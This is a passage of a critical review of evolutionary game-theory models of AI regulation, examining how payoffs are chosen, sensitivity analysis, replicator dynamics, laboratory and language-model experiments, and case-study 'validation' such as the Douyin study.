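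The twelve preferences allow a fuller test. Companies in this model always lie when users don't adopt and regulators don't act. Their other three preferences can form five patterns, depending on whether market pressure alone, regulation alone, or the two together cover the cost of being truthful. Users either never adopt, adopt only from truthful companies, or always adopt. Regulators either never act, act only when companies are truthful and users adopt, or always act. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 kinds of payoff table.

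| Stable states | Kinds of payoff table |
|---|---|
| Only states with false content | 23 |
| Only states with truthful content | 12 |
| Both | 10 |

Truthful content can be stable in 22 of the 45 kinds of payoff table. The cost of truth exceeds what either market pressure or regulation could offset alone in only four of those 22, so the conclusion that both are necessary is correct only for those four. The 45 kinds are not equally likely, and real AI companies may well belong to one of the four, but establishing that would take data on costs, market returns and penalties.

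Li and colleagues also describe a "synergistic threshold effect" among rewards, fines and reputation loss. The companies' condition adds these terms together, so more of one makes up for less of another. The model does contain mutual reinforcement, but it works through users. Regulation makes companies truthful, truthful companies attract users, and market pressure reaches companies only after that.

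### Rewards, fines and who pays for them

Li and colleagues' first recommendation is to combine rewards with fines, because they argue that rewards alone cannot offset production costs and that punishment alone may discourage compliance. But reward and fine enter their equations only as a sum, F(1 + α), so only the total affects the results. A reward of 11 with no fine (F = 11, α = 0) and a reward of 0.1 with a fine of 10.9 (F = 0.1, α = 109) both sum to 11, so they produce identical equations and identical paths.

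The two policies look the same because the regulator's payoff never includes the cost of the reward. Suppose instead that the regulator pays the reward F to each truthful company and keeps the fine from each untruthful one, with everything else at the usual values. In the good state, (1, 1, 1), a regulator's advantage from acting is 3 before it pays any rewards. A reward of 0.1 reduces this advantage to 2.9, and the state is stable. With a reward of 11, the regulator would gain 8 by stopping, so the state is no longer stable.

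Under the pure reward, no corner is stable. If companies are truthful and regulators stop paying, companies gain 4 by lying. Users then leave, regulators gain 2 by resuming payment, and companies gain 1 by telling the truth again, so regulators must pay the reward again. A government that counted the reward as spending would prefer fines, since nobody pays a fine once everybody complies. Yao and colleagues' privacy model can represent this difference because it counts subsidies as government spending.

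### Numbers chosen to produce a result

Simulations could in principle test conclusions like these, but many authors choose the payoffs to satisfy the stability conditions. Li and colleagues wrote down the stability conditions for four corners, set the parameters to satisfy each in turn, and ran the equations from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each run went to the intended corner, which they describe as verifying the theory.

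Such a run can reveal a mistake in the algebra or the code, or a second stable state where the path ends up. It provides no evidence about companies or regulators. It can also fail as a check on the arithmetic. Li and colleagues write that in their first run companies rise to full truthfulness while users and regulators fall to zero, which would be the corner (1, 0, 0). That corner is never stable, and their parameters lead to (0, 1, 0), where only the users' share rises. They also did not simulate (1, 1, 0), the corner that contradicts their main conclusion.

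Choosing payoffs to fit an assumed preference is also common outside AI. *Game theoretic research on strategies for medical carbon neutrality stakeholders* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) models government, public hospitals, drug companies and the public, and gives the reasoning for each number. One row of its table starts from the premise that hospitals prefer weak enforcement of carbon rules, gives the inequality this requires, and then lists five values that satisfy it, including a short-term profit of 10 from weak enforcement.

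Xie and colleagues then set that profit to 4, 7 and 10 in turn and found that hospitals enforce less as it rises. With their other four values, the inequality reverses at a profit of 8. The simulation therefore reproduced its own assumption, and the advice to reduce hospitals' short-term profits follows from the same line of the table.

Other papers describe this procedure in the language of empirical work. *Dynamic reward-penalty incentives and occupational health governance* describes its parameters as "calibrated to satisfy the stability condition". *Rejection or support?*, a model of whether firms hire older workers, uses the conditions for a stable state to fill in values missing from an earlier study, then treats the convergence of all paths to that state as a test of validity. Changing one coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3 reverses one of the conditions.

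### The life cycle of an AI industry

In *Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy*, the model of companies, government and auditors whose dynamic penalties an earlier section examined, Cheng and colleagues use the same method to describe three stages of the AI industry, with a set of payoffs for each. In the initial stage companies break the rules, in the development stage they comply, and in the crisis stage they collude with auditors.

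A reader cannot reproduce any of the three because the published sets leave out P2, the basic fine for a negligent auditor. The study's stability conditions give the values P2 would need.

| Stage | Stable state reported | Fine P2 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Companies break the rules; auditors are strict | More than 64 |
| Development | Companies comply; auditors are strict | Any |
| Late development | Companies comply; auditors are negligent | Less than the cost of an audit minus 20 |
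| Crisis | Companies and auditors collude | Less than 92.5 |

Government supervises actively in every row, but this too is assumed, because Cheng and colleagues stipulate that it gains a large reputational benefit from doing so.

The fourth set of payoffs in the study, used for the fluctuating case, does include the fine P2, at 15. If the same fine applied in the initial stage, the reported state would not be stable, because auditors would gain 98 by colluding. Companies would then gain 22 by complying, after which auditors would gain 20 by being strict. Companies would then gain 31 by breaking the rules again, so the initial stage would cycle endlessly.

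If the omitted fine were between 64 and 92.5, the reported states would be stable in the initial and crisis stages. But with the crisis payoffs, full compliance is also stable whenever the fine is above 20, so whether the crisis occurs would depend on the starting point. Above 92.5, full compliance is the only stable state and the crisis disappears.

The crisis also depends on Cheng and colleagues' choice to set a rule-breaking company's revenue at four times that of a compliant one. With the other crisis payoffs unchanged, collusion is profitable only if this multiple is above about 3.8. The equations also don't move the industry from one stage to the next. Cheng and colleagues change the payoffs between stages themselves, so the sequence is an assumption about how AI markets develop.

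The study bases its values on an earlier study and on the opinions of technology companies, government departments and scholars, but does not give the source of each value. It acknowledges that it lacks empirical evidence.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Modellers usually address doubts about their numbers with a *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much the output changes when the inputs do. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and holds the rest at their baseline. Li and colleagues' sweeps change one or two inputs at a time.

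The results depend on the baseline. Li and colleagues found that the value users get from accurate information, V1, had no effect on whether users adopt. They correctly explain that companies in those runs end up producing only false information, so users never receive the accurate information that V1 measures. If the baseline has truthful companies, V1 can decide whether users stay. Li and colleagues recommend that governments raise the perceived value of accurate information, but their sweep doesn't support this.

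Changing one input at a time can also make two inputs look unimportant when they matter in combination. Suppose truthful content lowers its producer's payoff by 10, and market pressure and regulation each add 4. Increasing either to 5.5 brings their total to 9.5, and truthful content is still unstable. Increasing both brings the total to 11, which makes truthful content stable.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to make the general objection to varying one input at a time. If three inputs are the axes of a cube, varying each one separately from the centre reaches only points within the sphere that touches the cube's faces. The corners, where several inputs are extreme together, go untested. The sphere fills about half the cube, but the equivalent proportion falls to a quarter of one per cent with ten inputs and about a hundredth of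 one per cent with the thirteen in Li and colleagues' model.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers in 19 fields for *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) and judged that 42 per cent failed to explore the space of inputs properly. Varying one input at a time is adequate if a model is linear, but they could confirm linearity in only 7 per cent of the papers. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), Kozlova and Yeomans found that 66 per cent of 131 papers on valuing flexible investments also varied one input at a time, and only four used a global method.

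This criticism applies only partly to evolutionary games. The table of stability conditions already gives the stable corners exactly for every combination of payoffs, so a sweep isn't needed to find them. A sweep could show which stable state the system reaches from a given start. But that depends on many payoffs at once, so changing one at a time works worst there.

### Global methods and their own assumptions

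A *global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. The most common version uses *Sobol' indices*. An input's first-order index is the expected fraction of the output's variance that would disappear if we knew the input's true value. Its total index adds the share that comes from its interactions with other inputs.

In the misinformation model, for example, suppose the cost of truth is 10, and market pressure and regulatory pressure are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 10. The output is 1 if their sum exceeds 10, meaning that companies facing adopting users and active regulators prefer the truth, and 0 otherwise. Each pressure then has a first-order index of one third, the share of the output's variance it explains alone. The remaining third comes from their interaction, which a one-at-a-time analysis cannot detect.

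*Monte Carlo filtering* is often easier to interpret when the question is which outcome occurs. The analyst runs the model on many randomly drawn sets of inputs, groups the runs by outcome, and compares the inputs between groups. In the example, regulatory pressure averages 6.7 in the runs where companies prefer the truth and 3.3 in the others.

The results of these methods depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If market pressure in the example can only vary between 4 and 6, the first-order index of regulatory pressure rises to 87 per cent and that of market pressure falls to 1 per cent. The model has not changed, but an analyst could now report that markets hardly matter. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared several global methods and found that they mostly ranked inputs alike, but that the choice of ranges was particularly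 critical for all of them. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, note that local methods avoid this choice but describe the model at only one point.

Global sensitivity analysis is practical for evolutionary models. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) applies two such methods, Sobol' indices and PAWN, to five parameters of an evolutionary model. The Sobol' indices showed larger effects than PAWN did on how zero-sum the evolved games were, which suggested that the parameters interact.

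In AI governance, Song and Song's four-party model of short-video platforms comes closest to this standard. They state that their baseline values are illustrative and preserve an intended ordering, in which platform revenue and reputation losses are largest and production costs are smallest. Their main results held when they varied the values by up to 30 per cent, which is good evidence that the results do not depend on the exact numbers. The test does not show whether the ordering is right, because changes of up to 30 per cent keep most of it in place.

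Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modellers avoid global analysis partly because an honest account of the uncertainty may give an inconveniently wide range of results. They add that such an analysis almost always finds errors in a model. An analyst who drew the auditors' starting share at random in the credit-entropy model would soon have found its infinite fine.

### A million random games

Song and colleagues went further and drew the payoffs themselves at random, each independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and kept them fixed throughout each game. Each party has two strategies, and players interact in pairs, within or across parties, so a two-party game has 16 payoffs and a three-party game has 36. For each setting, they generated a million games, solved for the equilibria, and tested the stability of each one.

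| Outcome | Two parties | Three parties |
|---|---|---|
| No stable state | 0.74% | 1.30% |
| One stable state | 64.65% | 57.28% |
| Several stable states | 34.62% | 41.42% |
| Fully mixed equilibrium exists | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| Fully mixed equilibrium exists and is stable | 5.4% | 0.96% |

With a third party, a game is more likely to have several stable states and much less likely to have a stable full mixture. Partial mixtures are more common than the last row suggests. In three-party games, each of the eight corners is stable with probability 1/8, so a game has on average one stable corner, plus about 0.5 stable states in which at least one party is mixed.

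These frequencies depend on what the modeller treats as random. For two parties, Song and colleagues also drew the coefficients of the replicator equations at random, rather than deriving them from random payoffs. A fully mixed equilibrium then existed in 8.3 per cent of games, compared with 21.6 per cent when they drew payoffs, and was stable in 2.1 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent.

The difference arises because one payoff usually enters several coefficients. A party can be mixed while the other is unanimous only if its bracket is positive at one end of the edge and negative at the other. This happens on a third of edges if payoffs are random, but on a quarter or fewer if coefficients are random, because the bracket's values at the two ends are then more alike on average. Describing the payoffs as "uncertain" is therefore not specific enough, since the result depends on whether the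 payoffs or the coefficients are drawn at random.

The games also differ from the standard model in that members of the same party affect one another's payoffs, which is why a full mixture can be stable. Song and colleagues separately examined the standard two-party case, which they call *diversity games*, and confirmed that a fully mixed equilibrium exists in a quarter of these games and is never stable. They did not report a standard three-party case.

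If the payoffs in a standard three-party game are drawn independently from any one continuous distribution, each of the twelve preferences is equally likely to go either way, so all 4,096 possible patterns of preferences are equally likely.

| Stable corners | Standard two-party games | Standard three-party games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 23.5% |
| One | 75% | 54.5% |
| Several | 12.5% | 22.0% |

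Games with several stable states are therefore about half as common in the standard three-party model as in Song and colleagues' games, and games with no stable state are far more common. Part of the gap may be because encounters in their games involve only two players, while the standard model's eight-row payoff table allows all three parties to interact at once. With arbitrary payoffs, the usual search for a single stable corner in the standard model has only a slightly better than even chance of finding exactly one.

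Payoffs in AI regulation are constrained, since a fine never makes cheating more attractive and users never prefer false information to true. Such constraints explain why Li and colleagues' model always has a stable state, although a quarter of random games have none. Song and colleagues present their frequencies as benchmarks for particular random models and suggest repeating the exercise with correlated or empirically based payoffs. A modeller who is sure of some of the twelve preferences can already fix those, try every combination of the others, and publish all the outcomes instead of only the one produced by a chosen set of numbers.

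## Do regulators, companies and users adjust as the equations say?

Basins of attraction, averages over a cycle and the effect of a larger fine all depend on how members of each party change their behaviour. Papers on AI regulation nearly always use the replicator equation to model these changes.

A simple rule of imitation produces the equation. Suppose that every so often a company looks at another company, chosen at random. If the other company earns less, the first one carries on as before. If it earns more, the first one adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Let x be the share of companies using strategy A, which pays a, while strategy B pays b, and let a be the larger. Only companies using B switch. They make up 1 − x of the party, each meets a company using A with probability x, and each then switches at a rate k(a − b). The share of A therefore changes at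 the rate

x' = k x(1 − x)(a − b)

The formula is the same if b is larger, because the companies using A then switch instead. With the constant k set to 1, it is the first section's equation for companies. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit this rule, called *proportional imitation*, to Schlag.

The derivation assumes, like the standard model, that the parties are very large and encounters are random, although Hofbauer and Sigmund say x can also be read as an average over many copies of the same population. It also assumes that companies can see what a peer earns and do not look ahead.

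Small changes to the adjustment rule alter the results. If companies and regulators in the inspection game copy any peer who earns more, however slight the difference, the violation and inspection rates still cycle for ever. But from a start of 50 per cent each, violation now averages 24 per cent instead of 20, and doubling the fine raises that average to 29 per cent. If companies and regulators instead switch from time to time to whichever strategy currently earns the most, the rates spiral in to 20 per cent violation and 40 per cent inspection and stay there.

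### Users

Users fit the equation best, because there are many of them and people do copy one another's choice of software. The assumption of random encounters is harder to defend. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which language models play all three parties, lists among its limitations that real users divide into market niches and choose which AI system to use. In the standard model, users adopt or avoid AI output as a whole, so a truthful company attracts no more of them than an untruthful one.

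Imitation also requires users to know how well a choice has turned out. Someone who believes a false answer may never discover the error, and friends who see that person using the product learn only that it is popular. If users copy what is common, adoption becomes more attractive as it spreads, so the bracket in the users' equation contains their own share y. The model is then outside the standard class, and widespread adoption and widespread avoidance are more likely to both be stable.

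### Companies that plan ahead

The finite-population methods described earlier account for how few companies build advanced AI systems, but they still assume that companies copy peers who are currently doing better.

Planning ahead can change the outcome. In the misinformation model with K = 8, where K is the reward plus the fine, the bad state is stable because a lone truthful company loses 2. Now suppose one company supplies the whole market and foresees that users will come back once its output is reliable. Being truthful costs it 10, but it gains 8 from regulation, compared with being false, and 3 from the returning users. It ends up 1 better off than in the bad state, so it will switch if it can bear the losses until users come back. It would do so at any K above 7, whereas imitators need a K above 10. The same calculation applies to one company among many if users can tell which company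 is truthful and adopt only its output.

A company can also use foresight against the regulator. In the inspection game, regulators lose by inspecting whenever violation is below 20 per cent. A single firm that understood this could violate 19 per cent of the time, wait for inspections to stop, and then gain 4 from each violation. That is an average of 0.76 per encounter, compared with zero at the mixed equilibrium. Doubling the fine would not affect this firm, because nobody would be inspecting.

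Companies in the standard model do not compete with one another. Buscemi and colleagues point out that developers race each other, may move to escape burdensome rules, and may treat compliance as a selling point, which would lower the net cost of complying. Each of these would make a company's payoff depend on what other companies do.

### A government with nobody to copy

In *Can energy saving and emission reduction policies promote green transformation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) model government, enterprises and the public in China. They define x as the probability that the government supervises rigorously, which is the usual interpretation when a party has one member. They warn that the replicator equation may be inaccurate for populations that are small or change abruptly.

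The equations look the same under this reading, but the derivation from copying does not survive it. The factor x(1 − x) came from the chance that members with different strategies meet, and a lone government has no peer to meet. Advocates of the equation can reply that it is a rough model of learning, and there is a precise version of that defence. Suppose that a government enforces with probability x and that payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each decision it becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, in proportion to the payoff. Enforcing earns a and raises x by a(1 − x). Not enforcing earns b and lowers x by bx. The average change is

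x · a(1 − x) − (1 − x) · bx = x(1 − x)(a − b)

which is the replicator equation again. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that players who learn in this way follow the equation closely for a limited time if each step is small. Over a long enough run, though, chance drives such a learner to always making the same choice, even where the equation predicts endless cycling.

This defence suits an inspectorate that decides hundreds of cases a year and can adjust gradually, but not a legislature that votes once on whether to have an AI law. A one-off decision also affects every company at the same time. Suppose a government tosses a weighted coin each January and enforces all year with probability 40 per cent. Companies then face either certain inspection or none that year, rather than a 40 per cent chance of inspection. Any company that sees the result will comply if the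 government is enforcing and violate if it is not.

Law constrains the regulator further. Officials may have a duty to investigate complaints whether or not it benefits the regulator, and only others can change their budget and powers. Some settings, however, do have a population of regulators. Li, Wang and colleagues describe local governments that a central government rewards for strictness and holds to account for laxity. A local government could observe its neighbours and copy the ones that do well, as the equation requires.

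### What a government's payoff measures

The payoffs in the Chinese energy model also raise the question of whose interests "the government" pursues. When enterprises adopt cleaner production, the government receives the same environmental and reputational benefit whether it supervises strictly or loosely, so the benefit doesn't affect its choice between the two. Pollution's harm to the public appears only in the public's payoff. The government's incentives to supervise strictly are the fines it collects, the credit it gets when the public monitors enterprises, and the central government's reward and penalty. Its main costs are supervision and the subsidies it pays.

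This is a plausible description of officials who answer to a superior, but it makes it less clear whom the policy advice is for. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that government reward the public for acting as a watchdog, yet the equations are already supposed to predict what the government in the model does. Only someone outside the game, here the central government, could change the rewards that local officials respond to.

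The game that language models play in Buscemi and colleagues' experiment avoids part of this confusion. Its regulators earn revenue when users adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales, and may also receive a government reward for catching an unsafe developer. Government can vary that reward without being a player in the game. But the regulators gain from adoption whether or not the adopted systems are safe, which is a strong assumption about a safety agency's motives.

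### One clock for three parties

The standard equations assume that regulators, companies and users all adjust on the same timescale, although people can change their habits within weeks, companies release products every few months, and legislation takes years. Modellers can easily multiply each equation by its own speed factor. Such factors arise naturally in Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey when the same individuals switch between two roles, and the role they take up more often evolves faster.

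How fast each group adjusts can decide which stable corner a path reaches, as the misinformation model showed, and it also changes the size of cycles. Suppose that regulators in the inspection game adjust at a tenth of the speed of firms. Average violation is still 20 per cent and average inspection 40 per cent. But from a start at 50 per cent each, violation swings more widely, between about 1 and 63 per cent instead of 3 and 52 per cent at equal speeds. Inspection swings less, between 27 and 54 per cent instead of 14 and 71 per cent. Small cycles take about three times as long.

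A new law takes effect on a particular date rather than gradually, and payoffs can change several times between one law and the next as costs fall and new products replace old ones. To account for this difference in speed, a modeller could drop the regulator's equation, treat the law as fixed, and ask where companies and users would settle under each possible law. The results of this two-party model would be easier to compare with what happens after a law changes.

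### Inspection games in the laboratory

Experiments with people can test the adjustment rule. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play an inspection game for 30 rounds. Half could steal from another participant, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief and earned 10 for catching a theft. The computer rematched everyone at random each round, as the replicator equation requires. The penalty for a detected theft rose from 6 to 25 points halfway through one experiment and fell from 25 to 6 halfway through the other.

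The mixed equilibrium, which is also the average of a replicator cycle, has 50 per cent theft at either penalty, so the larger penalty should reduce inspection but not theft. The observed figures in the table are ranges covering the middle half of the 15 rounds.

| Penalty | Theft: predicted | Theft: observed | Inspection: predicted | Inspection: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
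| 6, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

The larger penalty reduced both theft and inspection. Inspectors inspected less, as Tsebelis argued police would, but the drop was far smaller than the theory predicts, so potential thieves had more reason not to steal.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated agents who respond to their own past experience with some randomness. Without randomness, the simulated rates oscillated widely around the equilibrium. Agents whose decisions were about half random came close to the human data. Rauhut and Junker chose that proportion after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they assumed. However, logit choice, the noisy rule introduced earlier, also implies less theft under the larger penalty. With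 σ = 0.1, theft falls from 55 to 34 per cent and inspection from 51 to 46 per cent. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that a larger fine leaves average violation unchanged, at least for people who meet as strangers and play for about half an hour.

A regulator and a large AI company may deal with each other for years. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) studied pairs who met repeatedly. An employee could work or shirk, and an employer could pay to inspect. In the equilibrium for a single round, employees shirk 75 per cent of the time and employers inspect 75 per cent of the time. The employers in the study inspected 70 per cent of the time, but the employees shirked only 46 per cent of the time.

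Some employers could also spend up to five points responding to what the employee had done, taking three points from the employee or giving three for each point spent. A selfish employer in a single round would never do either, so in theory these powers should have no effect. When employers could use them only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29 per cent with either sanctions or rewards. When they could give rewards without inspecting, it fell to 15 per cent. Letting employers impose sanctions without inspecting did not make sanctions more effective.

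Theory allows such results because the game is repeated. Two players who expect to meet again can sustain a bargain in which the employee mostly works and the employer mostly does not inspect, because either can punish a breach later. The replicator equation excludes such bargains because its players meet at random and do not remember whom they met. In this respect, the experiment is closer than the equation to the relationship between a regulator and a frontier AI company, though an employer may reward good work at will and a public regulator usually cannot hand out money for it.

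### Do groups of people cycle?

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) provides some of the clearest evidence on cycling. In eleven sessions, groups of eight people played variants of rock-paper-scissors. Each participant played against the average of the group for three minutes at a time, with a coloured map on the screen showing which choices were currently earning the most. All the variants had the same mixed equilibrium, in which players choose two of the strategies a quarter of the time each and the third half the time. Theory predicted that cycles would die out in one variant and persist in two others, running in opposite directions.

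Cycles appeared, and were clearest when participants could adjust their choices continuously but slowly. A typical three-minute period contained about ten cycles. They ran in the predicted direction in every variant, and were larger where theory predicted an unstable equilibrium. They also persisted where theory predicted they would vanish, and the group stayed about 0.1 from equilibrium. In the unstable variants, the replicator equation predicts swings that grow until nearly everybody is playing the same strategy. The observed swings were smaller than that, and smaller than those predicted for players who always choose the best response. Cason and colleagues conclude that noisy best responses describe the data better.

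Average play was still close to the equilibrium. In the stable variant with slow adjustment, the three strategies had average shares of 24, 27 and 50 per cent. A modeller could therefore trust the predicted average and direction of a cycle more than its predicted size.

The experiment had one population rather than three parties, and its participants could immediately see what every choice would earn. No company knows that much about the returns to cutting corners. The experiment shows that people can produce the cycles predicted by evolutionary theory under favourable conditions, but it does not test whether they do so by imitation.

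### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi and colleagues replaced the equations with three copies of a language model, telling one it was a user, one a developer and one a regulator. They described the game and its payoffs in text and recorded what each copy chose. The user could trust the AI system or not, the developer could comply with safety rules or not, and the regulator could enforce the rules or be lenient. Each game used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large for all three roles. The games lasted one round or ten, and the players could not communicate.

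Buscemi and colleagues compared language-model agents with a finite-population version of the evolutionary model, which usually predicted that users would trust, developers would be unsafe and regulators would be lenient. In the one-round game, GPT-4o users mostly did not trust, developers were divided, and regulators often enforced, especially when the reward for catching an unsafe developer was large. Buscemi and colleagues describe the agents overall as more pessimistic than the model.

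That label covers sharply different behavior by the two language models. When regulation was expensive, Mistral users still trusted, developers complied and regulators enforced. Buscemi and colleagues also ran a version in which users knew the regulators' reputation and trusted only if it was good. This made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, while Mistral users shifted toward distrust, developers toward unsafe development and regulators toward leniency. Over ten rounds, compliance by GPT-4o developers and regulators started high and declined, while trust and compliance among the Mistral agents dipped and then recovered.

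Some of the choices make no sense given the payoffs. In half the settings, a user gained 4 from trusting a safe system, 0.8 from trusting an unsafe one and nothing from refusing, so trusting was always better. Yet when regulation was expensive, users played by GPT-4o mostly refused. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices reflect real attitudes to AI in their training data. The models may equally have reacted to words in the prompt or processed the payoffs incorrectly.

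Agreement between such agents and an evolutionary model would be weak evidence about regulation, because both start from the same payoffs. An agent that works out its best reply will often reach the model's answer, whether or not any real company would behave that way. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the model describes the result of many rounds of copying, while a one-round choice is only a first move and the agents copied nobody. Consistent with this, the GPT-4o results moved closer to the model's predictions over ten rounds.

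Experiments could separate some of the explanations. If the same game with neutral labels, such as players A, B and C, produced more trust, the words "user" and "developer" would be responsible. If multiplying all the payoffs by ten changed the choices, the agents would not be responding to incentives alone. Buscemi and colleagues ran a related test, giving one agent a personality, such as a user who avoids risk or a developer who rushes. In the one setting they examined, nearly every combination led to distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation with both models, so a line of added description could make the models agree.

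Later work has found the same sensitivity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had language models share network capacity and compete as producers, and reports that the results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias toward cooperation persisted when successful strategies spread among 12 agents. It also discusses earlier work with hundreds of agents, in which newer models produced worse group outcomes. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language models steered only by a prompt struggle to reach stable outcomes when the equilibrium requires players to randomise, as in an inspection game.

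The experiment is most informative about language models. If a developer asks one how strictly to follow a safety rule, or an agency asks one which companies to inspect, its choices become part of the system that the game model is meant to describe. To account for those choices, a modeller would need to test the language models in use at the time, since GPT-4o and Mistral Large are several generations old and the behaviour of one could not have been used to predict the behaviour of the other.

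## Does matching a model to a real case test it?

Laboratory participants and language models only stand in for regulators and companies. Some modellers instead compare their model with a real company, region or industry, usually calling this *validation*. In this literature the word covers four procedures, and failing each one would mean something different.

| Procedure | What the researcher compares | What a mismatch would reveal |
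|---|---|---|
| Simulating the equations | A simulated path with the algebra | A mistake in the algebra or the code |
| Setting payoffs from documents or experts | The payoffs with outside information | A wrong payoff |
| Fitting a case | A known history with the model's stable states | Very little, if the researcher can still change the payoffs |
| Predicting | A forecast with data that played no part in building the model | A wrong payoff, a wrong rule of adjustment or a missing party |

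Li and colleagues' simulations of their misinformation model follow the first procedure. Researchers in neighbouring fields use the language of validation more loosely. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled companies' green investment under government regulation and public participation, and added a case-based example to "validate the theoretical findings". One of those findings is that the model has eight equilibrium points. This follows from the model's three equations, so no event at a company could support or undermine it. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic evolution game of regional innovation ecosystem with multiple actors under digitalization*, use Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing, for "validation analysis". They also criticise earlier research for lacking "mathematical and theoretical validation", so they use the same word for both a case study and algebra.

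Setting payoffs from outside sources is more useful, provided that the source measured the party in question. *Key stakeholder perceived value's influence on autonomous vehicles' privacy and security governance* (Lu and Xin, 2024) models companies, governments and consumers dealing with the privacy of self-driving cars. It uses *prospect theory*, a psychological account of decisions in which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In the model, the parties' attitudes to risk affected the outcome more than the cost of taking part did. Lu and Xin acknowledge that they did not investigate how sensitive the parties are to risk in different situations, so some of the most influential numbers in the model are among the least certain.

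### Douyin as a case

*Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI-Generated Disinformation Governance on UGC Platforms* (2026) contains a fuller case study. Three researchers at Xiangtan University in China modelled platforms that carry user-generated content (UGC), their users and the government. Platforms moderate AI-generated falsehoods actively or passively. Users either post honestly and report falsehoods, or don't report and sometimes spread falsehoods. Government supervises strictly or leniently. In the researchers' ideal state, (1, 1, 1), platforms moderate actively, users post honestly and report falsehoods, and government supervises strictly.

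The researchers based their baseline weights for gains and losses on estimates that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, using the choices of 25 graduate students. With those values, a loss of 10 counts as about 17 and a gain of 10 as about 7.6. The researchers applied these weights to platforms and governments as well as users. They took the platforms' costs and revenues from earlier game models and industry practice. They then chose the remaining payoffs, within what they considered realistic, so that (1, 1, 1) would be stable.

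For the case study they chose Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, as a leading platform and a typical case, though a leading platform may well be atypical. They changed the core payoffs to reflect Douyin's advanced AI review tools, strict penalties and rewards for users who report falsehoods, and left the rest at the baseline. The new simulation also ended at (1, 1, 1), and got there faster. They concluded that this confirmed that their main findings apply generally.

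The researchers compared one simulation with another, but compared neither with anything Douyin, its users or the government had done. They write in their data statement that "No new data were created or analyzed in this study."

The equations also guaranteed that (1, 1, 1) would still be stable. The researchers attribute the faster convergence to Douyin's lower governance costs, stronger rewards and penalties, and greater sensitivity to risk. The point was already stable in the baseline, and in the model each of these changes makes its stability conditions easier to meet. Lower moderation costs, for example, favour active platforms, and a heavier weight on losses makes passive moderation, malicious posting and lenient supervision less attractive.

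Some of the inputs were also nearly the same as the outcome. An observer would cite Douyin's advanced review tools, strict rules and working system for user reports as evidence that it moderates actively. The researchers used these features to set the payoffs, then described the resulting active moderation as an accurate reflection of Douyin.

They treated prospect theory much the same way. When they removed loss aversion from the model, it reached the ideal state less often, and they took this as a sign that the version with loss aversion was "more accurately capturing the real-world governance dilemma". But this result cannot show which version is more accurate unless we know how often real platforms reach the ideal state.

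One result in the study could be tested. When users were unwilling to monitor content, the simulated government ended up supervising leniently, though platforms and users still behaved well. This follows from the payoffs, because once platforms moderate actively, a lenient government loses only the trust of users who monitor. The model therefore rules out a stable state in which the government strictly supervises well-behaved platforms whose users rarely report anything. Records of user reports and enforcement actions on several platforms could show whether such a state occurs.

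### The appeal to credit ratings and the EU AI Act

*Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy*, the study of companies, government and auditors, uses real events both to build its model and to defend it. Cheng and colleagues begin with a story about the early mobile internet. The government of "a certain country" subsidised local companies, and the number of app developers more than tripled within three years. Some companies then colluded with third parties to fake progress reports and embezzle the subsidies. Cheng and colleagues argue that AI companies follow the same logic, and they built their model on that basis. The model's stages run from support through growth to collusion, as the story does, but this match is not evidence for the model because the model was based on the story. Readers cannot check the story either, because Cheng and colleagues do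 not name the country.

The researchers consulted companies about the payoffs, and the two they name both belong to China Mobile, which also employs one of the researchers. Expert opinion is a reasonable source for the size of a cost or a fine. But an expert who already believes that young AI companies cut corners may suggest numbers that produce this result, and the result would then not be independent evidence for that belief.

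In their conclusions, Cheng and colleagues say their mechanism is aligned with the EU's AI Act, under which designated bodies must assess high-risk systems before companies can sell them. This overstates the requirement, since the Act lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves. Even a perfect resemblance would show only that European lawmakers also saw a use for outside assessors. The model predicts behaviour, such as auditors becoming negligent when audits grow expensive, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so there is no record of how assessors behave under them.

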